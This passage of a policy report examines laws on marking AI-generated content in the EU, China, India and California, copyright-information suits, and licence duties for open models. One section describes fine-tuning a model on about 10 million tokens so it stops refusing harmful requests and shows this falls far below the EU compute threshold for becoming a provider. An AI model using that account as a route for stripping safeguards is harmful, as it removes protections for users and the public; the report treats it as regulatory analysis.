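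Deployers in complicated production chains should take proportionate steps to make sure that the audience sees their deep-fake labels. The guidelines suggest contract terms with distributing partners as one way to do this. This resembles a flow-down clause for visible labels, but it is limited to proportionate steps.

Article 50 also has no rule against removing another person's marks. Mallory, who replaced the manifest on an old video, would not violate it, since the footage is genuine and no AI system made or altered it. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) finds it unclear who would be liable under the Act, and how liability would divide along the supply chain, if someone removed the marks from a robustly marked deep fake and spread it widely. A professional who publishes the fake without disclosure violates Article 50(4), but an anonymous hobbyist doesn't, and the provider may have done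 all that was feasible. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, which may include deep fakes. Slaughter and May doubts that merely offering uploaders a labelling icon would protect a platform from enforcement under that law.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. The European Commission approved the English text on 20 July, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all language versions. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

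### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

Article 50 does not specify how a provider should mark content or what it should do with existing marks. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) fills in much of this detail. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the AI Office, wrote the Code, which appeared on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must carry out every measure that the Code introduces with "will". Measures introduced with "encouraged" or "may" are optional.

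Under Measure 1.2, when someone feeds marked content into a signatory's AI system, the signatory will keep the existing metadata and will not intentionally alter or remove it. This applies as far as it is technically feasible and if the metadata follows an open standard that the system can recognise. Signatories' use policies, terms or documentation will also prohibit intentional removal of metadata. For open-source systems and models, signatories need only tell users in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is best practice.

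| Measure | Status for signatories |
|---|---|
| Mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and a watermark | "Will", with narrow exceptions |
| Keep recognisable metadata on content that their AI system transforms | "Will", where feasible |
| Prohibit users from intentionally removing metadata | "Will"; a notice is enough for open-source releases |
| Refrain from supplying or promoting tools made to circumvent marks | "Will" |
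| Preserve metadata on a platform or search engine they run | "Encouraged" |
| Build watermarking into the model itself | "Encouraged" |
| Record the system's name, the company and the time | "Encouraged" |

Suppose a journalist uploads a photograph with a camera's Content Credentials to a signatory's AI editor and uses it to remove a lamp post. The edit breaks the original hard binding. The Code allows a signatory to modify or replace metadata when this is necessary to keep the information accurate and functional, so the editor can issue a new manifest that links to the camera's. If the editor instead discarded the camera's manifest and wrote one that recorded only the AI edit, that would be hard to reconcile with the duty to retain the original. The Code would not apply if the journalist used an ordinary cropping program without AI.

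The rule covers only metadata. A signatory need not preserve another company's watermark, and the compulsory term in its use policy need not mention watermarks. Bontcheva and colleagues address watermarks mainly by requiring marks that withstand alteration. Signatories must test their marking as a whole against compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and deliberate attacks. The promise not to supply circumvention tools does cover watermarks, and California's Act has no equivalent to it.

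Under the Code, signatories aren't responsible for whether third parties comply with the ban on removing the marking, and there is no equivalent of California's notice procedure for a licensee that disables it. A provider that includes the ban in its terms but never enforces it therefore appears to meet its commitment.

It is also uncertain how far the duty to preserve input metadata binds companies that have not signed the Code. The European Commission maintains in its question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, that the Code adds no obligations beyond the AI Act. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers to mark their own systems' output but does not mention marks that arrive with the input. A non-signatory could therefore argue that marking the edited photograph as AI-manipulated satisfies the article, even if the camera's credentials disappear.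 The Commission could answer that marking is neither interoperable nor reliable if it destroys earlier provenance. The article's wording seems to favour the non-signatory.

The Code does not name C2PA, but the press-standards body IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's description of signed metadata. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reposts this interpretation. Watermarks have no such common standard, so signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use. Until then, a fact-checker with a picture that has no metadata may have to try one company's tool after another.

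### How duties on model developers became recommendations

The experts originally wanted to reach further upstream. In the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025), Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues proposed four firm duties for signatories that develop models:

- Those releasing open-weight models or systems would encode a mark in the weights during training.
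- All developers of generative models would have marking in place before putting a model on the market.
- They would supply a detector for those marks.
- Where others could build systems on their models, they would also supply forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation in content that carries no mark.

The draft also had a broader preservation rule. Signatories would retain all "existing detectable marks" on input, with no exception for cases where this was not feasible, and their terms would prohibit removing any kind of mark.

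Most of this had softened by March 2026. The second draft, published by the European Commission (2026), only "encouraged" signatories that provide models to mark at the model level. It dropped the separate measure for open weights and limited the duty to keep marks on input to metadata, where feasible. It already contained the exception that lets open-source developers give notice instead of imposing a prohibition. The June text kept the recommendation on model-level marking and narrowed the compulsory ban on removing marks so that it covered only metadata.

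Slaughter and May call the Code's reduced demands on model developers a significant change, and observe that it brings the Code into line with Article 50, whose duties apply only to systems. This is a good legal reason for the change, because a voluntary code meant to show compliance with an article can hardly include duties for people the article doesn't cover.

Abandoning the measure leaves a gap for open-weight models, whose users can leave out any watermarking code that is separate from the weights. A mark in the weights would have been in every copy. But the first draft's glossary describes the security of such a mark as "inherently limited", because the key to the watermark has to be shipped, at least implicitly, with the model, and a determined user could find it. The measure would have done more against app builders who forget the marking code than against people who deliberately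 remove the mark, and app builders are already responsible under Article 50.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes a similar weakening of other requirements. Fingerprinting and logging, which the first draft required "where necessary", became optional. Some requirements became more exact. For example, signatories must now watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), though the Code accepts that these watermarks may be less reliable than those in very long text.

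### Who has signed

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the Code as of 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image models. xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Amazon and Adobe are not on the provider list. Hugging Face, the largest model hosting site, is on neither list.

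A company that hasn't signed the Code still has to comply with Article 50. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way of showing compliance, so a signatory can point to the Code's measures. Any other company must show that its own methods are adequate, and different national authorities may assess them separately. A company's absence from the list of signatories is therefore weak evidence about whether it marks its output, but it does mean the company has not promised under the Code to preserve the metadata on what users upload.

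Several of the signatories also run large platforms. Meta, for instance, must retain metadata when its AI system transforms a picture, but the Code only encourages it to retain the same metadata when a user posts the picture on Instagram.

### When a modifier becomes the provider of a model

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can serve many purposes. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*, must also assess and reduce that risk. A person who removed a model's safety tuning would take on some of these duties if they became its provider.

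Under the European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Even then, the new provider's duties are limited to the modification.

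Suppose a developer trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six, which gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now somebody trains the model on a further 10 million tokens so that it stops refusing harmful requests. This takes

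6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁷) = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations,

which is 500,000 times too little to reach the threshold. To cross it, the modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. The exact size of the example hardly matters, since an assumption that was wrong by a factor of a thousand would still leave the modification 500 times below the line.

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The modification described above used about 1/70,000 of the lower threshold.

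Compute is a reasonable proxy for new abilities, because large gains in ability usually take a lot of training, but it is a poor proxy for the loss of safeguards. Removing safety tuning adds no knowledge to a model but makes what is already there available to anyone. The Commission called its test indicative, and systemic risk is one of the things a significant change can affect. A regulator could therefore argue that removing the safety tuning of a very capable model makes the modifier a provider, regardless of the compute used. Nobody who relied on the published compute threshold would expect that, and the argument would be far weaker for an 8-billion-parameter model that never posed systemic risk.

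The same person can also be a provider under one of the two EU tests but not the other. Someone who retrains a model on 10 million tokens and offers it as a chatbot under their own brand is probably the provider of a new *system*, and must mark its text. But they are not the provider of a new *model*, so the general-purpose rules don't require them to assess how the retraining affected its refusals.

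### China's ban on malicious removal

China regulates more of the chain. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, issued in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other bodies, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require both *explicit* labels, which people can see or hear, such as a caption on a picture, and *implicit* labels, which are entries in the file's metadata. An implicit label records that AI made the content and gives the name or code of the service and a reference number. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

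Services that generate content must add the implicit label and, where the content could confuse or mislead the public, the explicit one. Platforms that spread content must check the metadata of what users upload. If the metadata contains an implicit label, the platform shows a notice that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user declares the content to be synthetic, the platform shows a notice that it may be AI-generated. If the platform detects other traces of AI, it shows a notice that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling materials.

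In each of these cases the platform also adds its own entry to the metadata. A mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, provides separate fields for the service that produced the file and the platform that spread it. If the orchid picture arrived at a Chinese platform with an implicit label, the platform would have to send it on with metadata identifying it as synthetic, even if it compressed the picture. This deals with careless loss more directly than the EU's encouragement does. But the standard doesn't require C2PA-style signatures, so a forger could rewrite the entries more easily.

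Article 10 of the Measures prohibits any organisation or individual from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the required labels, and from supplying tools or services that help others do so. It would cover Mallory if the Measures required the labels he removed, and it would cover the maker of his software, whom neither California's law nor Article 50 covers. The word "maliciously" presumably excludes a platform whose software drops metadata by accident. But the Measures don't define the word, so it is hard to say whether a designer who deletes a caption because it spoils a layout acts maliciously.

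An older rule may still apply to the designer. Article 18 of China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, in force since January 2023, forbids anyone to use technical means to delete, alter or hide the labels that those provisions require, even without malice. Under the Measures, the designer may lawfully ask the generating service for a copy without the explicit label, though the implicit label stays in the file. The service may supply the copy if its user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling, and it must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

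The Measures set no fines of their own. The cyberspace, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities handle violations under other laws. Where those laws provide no penalty, China's 2023 rules on generative AI services allow the authorities to warn the provider, criticize it publicly and order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

Enforcement against missing labels began before the Measures took effect. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration opened a campaign against the misuse of AI, including failure to label, and in June it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. That total also covers other offences, such as offering apps that undress people in photographs, so it is little help in estimating how often anyone has been punished for removing a label.

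### India's rule for online services

India notified its rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They amend the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*, which bind *intermediaries*, businesses that store or transmit information for other people. The amendment covers computer-generated or computer-altered audio and visual content that appears real and depicts a person or event in a way people would probably take for genuine. It excludes ordinary text, as well as good-faith edits such as colour correction and compression that don't materially change the content's meaning. It probably doesn't cover the orchid picture either, since the picture shows neither a person nor an event.

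An intermediary that offers tools for making such content must label it prominently. It must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible. An October 2025 draft would have required a visible label to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped that figure.

Under India's amendment, the intermediary must then not enable anyone to modify, suppress or remove the label, the metadata or the identifier. The ban does not require malice or knowledge. An app that put a "remove label" button next to its generated videos would violate it even if the firm meant the button for film-makers. The amendment has no procedure like the one in China's rules, which allow a service to provide a copy without the visible label on certain terms.

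The ban also applies only to services that offer generation tools and to the marks those services must attach, so it doesn't clearly cover a platform that strips metadata from a video made elsewhere. Social media services with more than 5 million registered users in India have a separate duty to ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and display a label if it is. A service that knowingly permits unlabelled synthetic content, or knowingly fails to act on it, has failed in its duty of care. A platform could therefore discard the metadata and still comply by showing its own label, although the copy a viewer downloads might then have no machine-readable history.

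An intermediary that breaks the rules faces no set fine, but it risks losing the protection of section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which shields intermediaries from liability for what their users post. If it does, a court can hold the company liable for a defamatory or obscene deepfake under whichever law applies to the content. A large platform could then have to pay far more than California's $5,000 a day, or nothing if nobody brings a case. This threat does little to deter a user who strips a label with software on her own computer, because she is not an intermediary and never had the protection. The amendment affects her only through the service's terms and whatever other law her video breaks.

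## The view that safeguards should bind every recipient

Some people think the law should require anyone who receives an AI model or its output to keep the safeguards that came with it, since a safeguard is useful only if it is still in place when the model or output reaches its last recipient. WITNESS argues this for provenance data, and the designers of Responsible AI Licences argue it for use restrictions, but neither group makes the same claim about safety tuning. Existing rules do not always impose such a duty. A person who strips the AI label from a video on her own computer may violate China's rules, but neither California's Transparency Act nor India's rules cover her.

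### Why a developer's compliance may not be enough

In its letter of 17 August 2026 supporting SB 1000, WITNESS argued that developers would have real marking duties under the bill, so the weak point was what happened after a system left their control. It wrote that a developer's own compliance "protects no one once a licensee modifies the system to drop its disclosures". California's platform duties would not address this, because they do not apply to a licensee who alters the system itself.

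This is right about the pictures that the altered system makes. But the developer's marks still help anyone who sees a picture from an unaltered copy, so the loss depends on how many people use the altered one. If the phone app in the orchid example has a million users, disabling marking in the app matters more than a thousand hobbyists doing the same.

WITNESS also worries that if licensees can drop the marks without consequence, some AI content will be clearly marked while similar-looking AI content has no mark, "teaching the public that markings are not a reliable signal at all".

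A simple calculation gives a sense of the problem. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-made, all of those had a mark to begin with, and genuine photographs never have one. If a share *s* of the marks survives, the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made is

(1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*).

That chance is 9% when 90% of marks survive. It rises to 26% when 66% survive, as in the earlier example of four fairly careful hand-offs. If one of the four hand-offs is bad and only 7% survive, it is 48%, so a viewer would do almost as well by guessing.

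The calculation supports half of WITNESS's conclusion. When marks are lost, a missing mark is uninformative, but a picture that still has one is as likely to be AI-made as before, unless the mark is forged. Viewers might understand this difference or might stop trusting marks altogether, and WITNESS cites no study showing which they do. Senator Becker used a similar worry about how people read unlabelled content to justify deleting the duty to offer visible labels, so the worry alone doesn't determine what the law should require.

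### A new disclosure after each edit

Cropping breaks Content Credentials by design, so WITNESS asked for them to be replaced after editing rather than preserved unchanged. Under its amendment, whenever a developer's AI system performed or enabled a minor modification to content with a required disclosure, the system "shall generate an updated disclosure reflecting the modification". The update would have had to preserve a link to the original, as far as technically feasible. A parallel amendment would have added the same duty to the licence terms that the bill then required developers to impose.

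The legislature adopted neither. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, has no sentence about updated disclosures. Legislators made licence termination optional. WITNESS had asked them to keep it compulsory, arguing that it was the only tool against a licensee who drops the marks. The final bill added another tool, a notice that requires a licensee to repair the system or stop using it.

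The amendment would have been narrower than the argument behind it. It would have helped the orchid user if she cropped her picture in an AI app, but not if she used an ordinary photo editor or the social platform resized the picture, because neither the editor nor the resizing software is a generative AI system. The amendment also covered only the disclosures that AI developers must attach, so it wouldn't have protected a camera's credentials on a genuine photograph. Much of the loss that WITNESS found on major platforms would therefore have continued.

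WITNESS's technical premise also fits credentials better than watermarks, because a watermark may survive a crop. But a manifest recovered through a watermark describes the picture before the crop, and only a new manifest could record what the editor changed.

### Why licence designers want terms to travel

The argument for use restrictions starts from a choice many developers face between releasing a model with no restrictions and keeping it to themselves. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a third option, a licence that restricts use. Several of them belong to Responsible AI Licenses, the organisation that promotes such licences.

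Supporters of this view argue that legislation is slow and has to be general, whereas a developer knows the weaknesses of a particular model. A translation model that gets many words wrong may be fine for leisure but dangerous for medical or legal documents. Its developer can restrict medical and legal use in the licence on the day of release.

The restrictions have to bind every recipient because no central authority oversees what people do with an open-weight model. If they bound only the first recipient, that person could pass the model to someone who had agreed to nothing. McDuff and colleagues cite copyleft as a precedent. All eight licences they compare require recipients to include the original restrictions. Apart from its restrictions, the OpenRAIL family allows unlimited use, modification and distribution.

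Seven of the eight also forbid publishing generated information without disclosing that a machine made it. If such a term bound every recipient, it would require labelling by people the marking laws don't cover. It would also apply to text, which California's law leaves out.

McDuff and colleagues maintain that restrictions deter misuse even without aggressive enforcement, because companies have legal teams that check what they sign. This is plausible for a company with assets and a reputation, but less so for an anonymous user. Their evidence is mostly about adoption. The number of Hugging Face repositories under RAIL licences rose from 209 in September 2022 to 41,700 in January 2024, when they made up 24% of repositories with a licence. These licences ranked only fourth by downloads. Much of the growth came from a few prominent models and their derivatives, so it partly reflects licences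 that fine-tuners inherited. McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four people, all of whom had chosen such a licence, but neither the interviews nor the adoption figures measure whether the terms changed anyone's behaviour.

Licence terms that bind every later recipient accumulate as models are combined. Suppose the fine-tuner combines her orchid model, whose licence forbids military surveillance, with another whose licence forbids medical advice. She and everyone after her must pass on both prohibitions. If one component is under the GPL, she may be unable to use an OpenRAIL licence. McDuff and colleagues want standard clauses and licence-scanning tools to make this manageable. They also concede that licences could become too restrictive, concentrate power or fail to work.

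### The ban on removing copyright information

A licence depends on a contract or on the licensor's copyright. In the United States, section 1202(b) of title 17, which Congress enacted in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, also directly binds people who never accepted a licence. It restricts the removal of *copyright management information*. Crouch (2024), in *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, notes that this term covers copyright notices, titles, the names of authors and owners, and terms of use. A C2PA manifest that names the photographer would probably qualify. A model's licence file might too, if copyright protects the weights, which is unsettled.

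The section forbids removing or altering the information, distributing information that someone has altered, and distributing works from which someone has removed it. The last prohibition makes the section a close precedent for binding every recipient, because it can apply to someone who only passes on a stripped copy.

*Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* (Levi and Broitman, 2024) explains the two knowledge requirements in the Act's ban on removing copyright management information. To be liable, a person must remove or alter the information intentionally and must know, or in a civil suit have reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal copyright infringement. A distributor must know that someone removed the information without authority, and must also meet the same requirement about infringement.

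Mallory, who put his own manifest on an old video, probably meets both requirements if the original manifest named the video's owner. He acted deliberately, and the switch helped hide an unauthorised copy. The owner could sue him, though neither California's Transparency Act nor Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers what he did.

A platform that loses metadata while resizing pictures is much harder to hold liable. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose property-listing software dropped the metadata from their pictures. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for the company because a general possibility that the loss might help infringers was not enough. More recently, a photographer sued the picture agency Shutterstock over images that contributors had uploaded. According to a case summary by the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, he lost his claims about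 copyright information because he had no evidence of the necessary knowledge or intent on Shutterstock's part. The Second Circuit affirmed that part of the decision.

### Suits against AI companies

Programmers relied on the same section against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. They alleged that Copilot, an AI coding tool, sometimes reproduced their open-source code without the notices their licences required. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim on 16 September 2026. Judge Miller explained in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that Copilot does not "remove or alter" information in an existing copy, because it creates a new work that never contained the information. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the result for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because the programmers' reading would have turned a narrow ban into a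 much broader ground for lawsuits.

The court did not consider whether the companies had removed information while preparing the training data, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. The news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet are making the same argument against OpenAI in another court. They allege that OpenAI stripped titles and authors' names when it extracted the text of their articles. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2024 for lack of standing, because the publishers had not shown the concrete injury that federal courts require to hear a case.

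The Second Circuit revived the suit on 4 December 2026 (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). According to Raw Story (2026), a plaintiff in the case, the court found standing plausible because the alleged extraction involved unauthorised copying, a long-recognised form of infringement. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the judges split two to one and that the majority left open whether removing the information is an injury in itself.

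Trial judges had already allowed similar claims to continue. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) describes one such ruling in The Intercept's suit against OpenAI, and the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) describes another in a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis. A claim by music publishers against Anthropic was due for a hearing on 21 October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). None of the rulings described here found an AI company liable for removing the information.

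Supporters of a general duty can draw on this history because American law has, since 1998, required people to leave attached information alone even if they have agreed to no contract. But the precedent protects copyright owners, while a missing AI mark mostly harms viewers. US copyright also requires a human author, so the orchid picture may have no copyright if the user contributed only a short prompt. In that case, removing its mark could not enable or conceal an infringement of copyright in the picture.

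*Doe v. GitHub* shows another limit. If the firm that built the phone app never downloaded the developer's marking code, its pictures never had a mark to remove. A ban modelled on section 1202 would then not cover the firm, even if it bound every recipient. Only a duty to add marks would, such as those California and the EU impose on suppliers of AI systems.

The precedent also gives little support for holding people liable for carelessly losing the data. California's ban on stripping by platforms is stricter in one respect, since it does not require the platform to foresee any harm, but it still applies only when the platform strips the data "knowingly". A duty that punished anyone who lost the data by accident would go well beyond both laws.

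### Who could comply, and who could check

Supporters of binding every recipient have to show that the people bound by the duty can comply with it, and that someone can check whether they did. This is easiest to show for marks on content. A large platform can issue a linked manifest when it resizes a picture, and a tester can check compliance by uploading a file with valid credentials and inspecting the copy that comes back.

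Someone who crops a picture on her phone can replace the credentials this breaks only if her software allows it, so it makes more sense to put the duty to replace them on the companies that make or run the software. Individuals could still have a duty not to remove marks maliciously, as in China. Anyone can comply with that duty, though violations would often be hard to prove.

Passing on use restrictions takes little effort for anyone who has them. The orchid fine-tuner could have copied the licence to her model's page in a minute. The next fine-tuner can't copy terms that she left out, and the Hugging Face audit by Xu and colleagues suggests that such gaps are common. A workable duty would cover the terms that a publisher received or could reasonably find. A hosting site could check automatically whether a model's page restates its parent's licence, though this would not show whether anyone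 obeys the licence.

The case is weakest for safety tuning, even among people who favour strong downstream duties. None of the 22 kinds of restriction that McDuff and colleagues identified forbids training a model to stop refusing requests. Someone could remove the safety tuning from a model under an OpenRAIL licence, restate every use restriction and still comply, because such licences restrict how people use a model rather than how it responds. One of the eight forbids hiding a system's known dangers from its users, which might at least oblige whoever removed the tuning to disclose the change.

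One remedy that Srikumar and colleagues discuss is for the developer to try to make the model resist later retraining. Recipients could obey a ban on deliberately removing safeguards simply by not doing so, but a duty to preserve safety tuning through ordinary fine-tuning is harder to define.

Suppose the original orchid model declines 95 of 100 harmful test requests, and the fine-tuned version declines 88 of a different 100. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

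√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 percentage points. The gap of 7 points is less than twice that, so it might be luck. With 1,000 requests for each model, the standard error would fall to about 1.2 points and the same gap would almost certainly be real. A regulator would still have to decide whether a drop from 95% to 88% counts as stripping a safeguard.

A duty to test the modified model and publish the result would avoid that decision. Srikumar and colleagues already name the developer as the main participant in safety evaluations and fine-tuners and app builders as secondary participants. A hobbyist would probably need a ready-made test to comply, but she would not need to know how to restore the refusals she had weakened.

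## The view that notice is enough for openly released models

Some companies that publish or host open-weight models argue that a developer should tell recipients about their marking duties but should not have to cut off anyone who ignores them. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs made this argument to California's legislature in June 2026, when a draft of SB 1000 would have required developers to terminate the licences of people who disabled a model's marking. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software and enforces its licences, replied that the companies had misdescribed how those licences work. The companies were mostly right that the draft conflicted with open-source licences, and the enacted law largely removed the conflict. Their claim that documentation alone would be enough was weaker.

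### The coalition's case

The dispute concerned the draft of 9 June, which CalMatters reproduces along with later versions. It required every licence for a generative AI system to make the system keep complying with the Act as far as technically feasible, and to let the developer revoke, suspend or terminate the licensee's authorisation if the licensee modified the system so that it no longer complied. A developer who knew that an identifiable licensee had done this had to terminate the authorisation within 72 hours. The licensee then had to stop using the system and making it available.

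GitHub announced the coalition's letter on 23 June. The coalition's main objection was that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, because people who build on somebody else's code need to know that their permission will last. It argued that compulsory revocation could create uncertainty across the software supply chain, particularly for projects that many volunteers build together.

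A museum that built an exhibit around the orchid model and left the marking on would have had little to fear, because the draft gave the developer no reason to terminate the museum's licence. The museum would have been less secure if it had adapted the model in good faith and the developer then decided that the new marks did not meet the Act's requirements. The developer had no duty to hear the museum's side, and the draft did not excuse the developer from terminating the licence if the museum promptly fixed the fault. People who modify models therefore did face uncertainty, though GitHub's account makes it sound more general than it was.

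GitHub also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the law already directly covers developers who modify and deploy AI systems. The legislative record supports this. According to a Senate analysis on the CalMatters page, SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold so that the duties would also fall on people who "download and modify open-source systems". That is some evidence that the orchid fine-tuner counts as a covered provider, although the Act's definition still doesn't specify how much modification is enough. But GitHub's argument worked only because of SB 1000, the bill the coalition wanted to amend. Under the 2024 Act, someone who modified a model and had fewer than a million users had no marking duty of their own.

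This argument also has a gap. A covered provider is someone whose system the public can access. Suppose a gossip site downloads an open image model, disables the marking and makes fake celebrity pictures in its own office. The public sees the pictures but can't use the system, so the site isn't a covered provider and has no direct duty to mark anything. The site is still a licensee that modified the system, so the draft's termination rule could have applied to it if the developer found out, while a rule that relied only on documentation would not.

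As an alternative, the coalition proposed the approach in the EU's Code of Practice, which lets developers of open-source models notify users of best practice in their documentation. This was likely to appeal to the bill's author, Senator Becker. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, his office describes his work with officials helping to develop the Code and presents SB 1000 as a way to make California's rules more interoperable with international standards.

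However, the EU has other rules that make up for such a light duty. Article 50 of the AI Act applies to whoever supplies a new system, as California's Transparency Act does, but it also requires professional users to disclose deep fakes, so the gossip site would have to label its pictures in the EU. California's Act has no equivalent duty for users, so if California had adopted the Code's notice rule alone, it would have had only part of the EU's arrangement.

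### Whether the models are open source at all

Bradley Kühn replied for the Conservancy on 3 July in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026). He called the dispute moot because no generative AI system in wide public use comes close to being free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share. He described the typical product as a thin proprietary interface to trade-secret software on a company's server. He added that GitHub had named no system whose distribution the law would prevent.

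The Software Freedom Conservancy also wrote a template letter, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, for its supporters to send to senators. The letter makes the more careful claim that none of the companies currently releases an "end-to-end" generative AI system under an open-source licence. WITNESS found the Conservancy's analysis persuasive and repeated the point to Becker.

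In 2024 Black Forest Labs, a member of the coalition, released the weights of its image model FLUX.1 schnell under Apache 2.0, but not the training data. Outsiders can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it, so the Conservancy has a reasonable argument that the system isn't free software "end-to-end".

But the draft applied whenever a developer "licenses its GenAI system to a third party", whether or not the system deserved that name. The Apache licence on a set of weights is irrevocable even if the training data is secret. Kühn's description also fits chatbots better than image models, and the Act does not require anyone to mark text. His objection shows that the coalition was speaking for fewer truly open systems than its name suggested, but not that the licences and the draft were compatible.

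### A model under Apache 2.0

Suppose the developer of the image model in the orchid example had released its weights and marking code under Apache 2.0, and the app firm had then disabled the marking.

Kühn accepts that permissive licences such as MIT are irrevocable, but points out that they let redistributors add terms. A company could therefore release a model under MIT together with any term California required. Apache 2.0 also lets people offer modified versions under additional or different terms, so the developer could have added the required terms to its next release.

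This would not have helped with the copies already in circulation. The app firm received its copy under plain Apache 2.0, and the developer can't add conditions to that permission afterwards. Anyone who disliked the new terms could also keep using the old release.

The new release would no longer have been open source either, as a critic argued in replies to a social media post by the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026). The compulsory terms would have restricted how people could modify the software. According to the critic, neither of the two standard tests allows this. These are the "four freedoms" of the free software movement and the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative uses to approve licences. Kühn is right that a developer could have obeyed the draft, but only by no longer using an open-source licence, which is close to GitHub's complaint.

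The critic also argued that disabling the marking gives a developer no grounds to terminate an open-source licence. Every such licence permits people to change the code, so a licensee who disables the marking has not breached it, and a developer who terminated the licence anyway would be in breach.

The first half of this holds for Apache 2.0. No clause ends its copyright permission because of an unwelcome modification, so a termination letter would probably not have affected the app firm's rights under copyright. It is less clear whether sending the letter would breach the licence. A developer could answer that state law compelled it to send the letter, and a letter with no legal effect may not harm anyone.

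A grant described as "irrevocable" can also have exceptions. Apache 2.0 ends a licensee's patent permission if the licensee sues over patents in the work. In an August exchange on the Open Source Initiative's licence-review mailing list, Smith (2026) noted in *For Approval* that version 3 of the GPL allows termination of the copyright licence when a licensee asserts a patent. The exchange was about OpenMDW, a licence for AI models, and whether termination for bringing a copyright claim fits the Open Source Definition. Open-source licences can therefore include some termination clauses, but these apply to lawsuits. A clause that ended the licence when someone modified the work would take away one of the main permissions the licence grants.

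But an irrevocable licence is only the copyright owner's permission, and it doesn't exempt anyone from legislation. California could forbid the app firm to run an unmarked image generator whatever the licence allowed, much as it can forbid someone to drive a car they own. The June draft was weak because the firm's duty to stop began only when the developer terminated the licence. If the termination was void, the firm could argue that its duty had never begun.

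### A model under the GPL

Kühn doubts that any of these companies would ever use version 3 of the GPL, but he argues that the licence could accommodate the draft. Rights under the GPL end automatically when someone violates its terms, so its users are already familiar with termination. He even welcomed SB 1000's change of wording from "revoke" to "terminate", because the GPL uses "terminate".

The critic's argument also applies here. The GPL ends a person's rights when they violate its terms, for example by distributing a program and withholding its source code. Disabling a marking function does not violate those terms, since the licence gives everyone the right to modify the program. The June draft would have required termination in this case and the GPL does not, even though both use the word "terminate".

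Kühn's stronger argument rests on section 12 of the licence, which covers outside obligations that conflict with the GPL. Someone who can't satisfy both when they *convey* a work (roughly, pass copies to others) "may not convey it at all". The section gives the example of someone who has agreed to collect a royalty from recipients who pass the program on. The GPL forbids such a royalty, so that person may not distribute the program.

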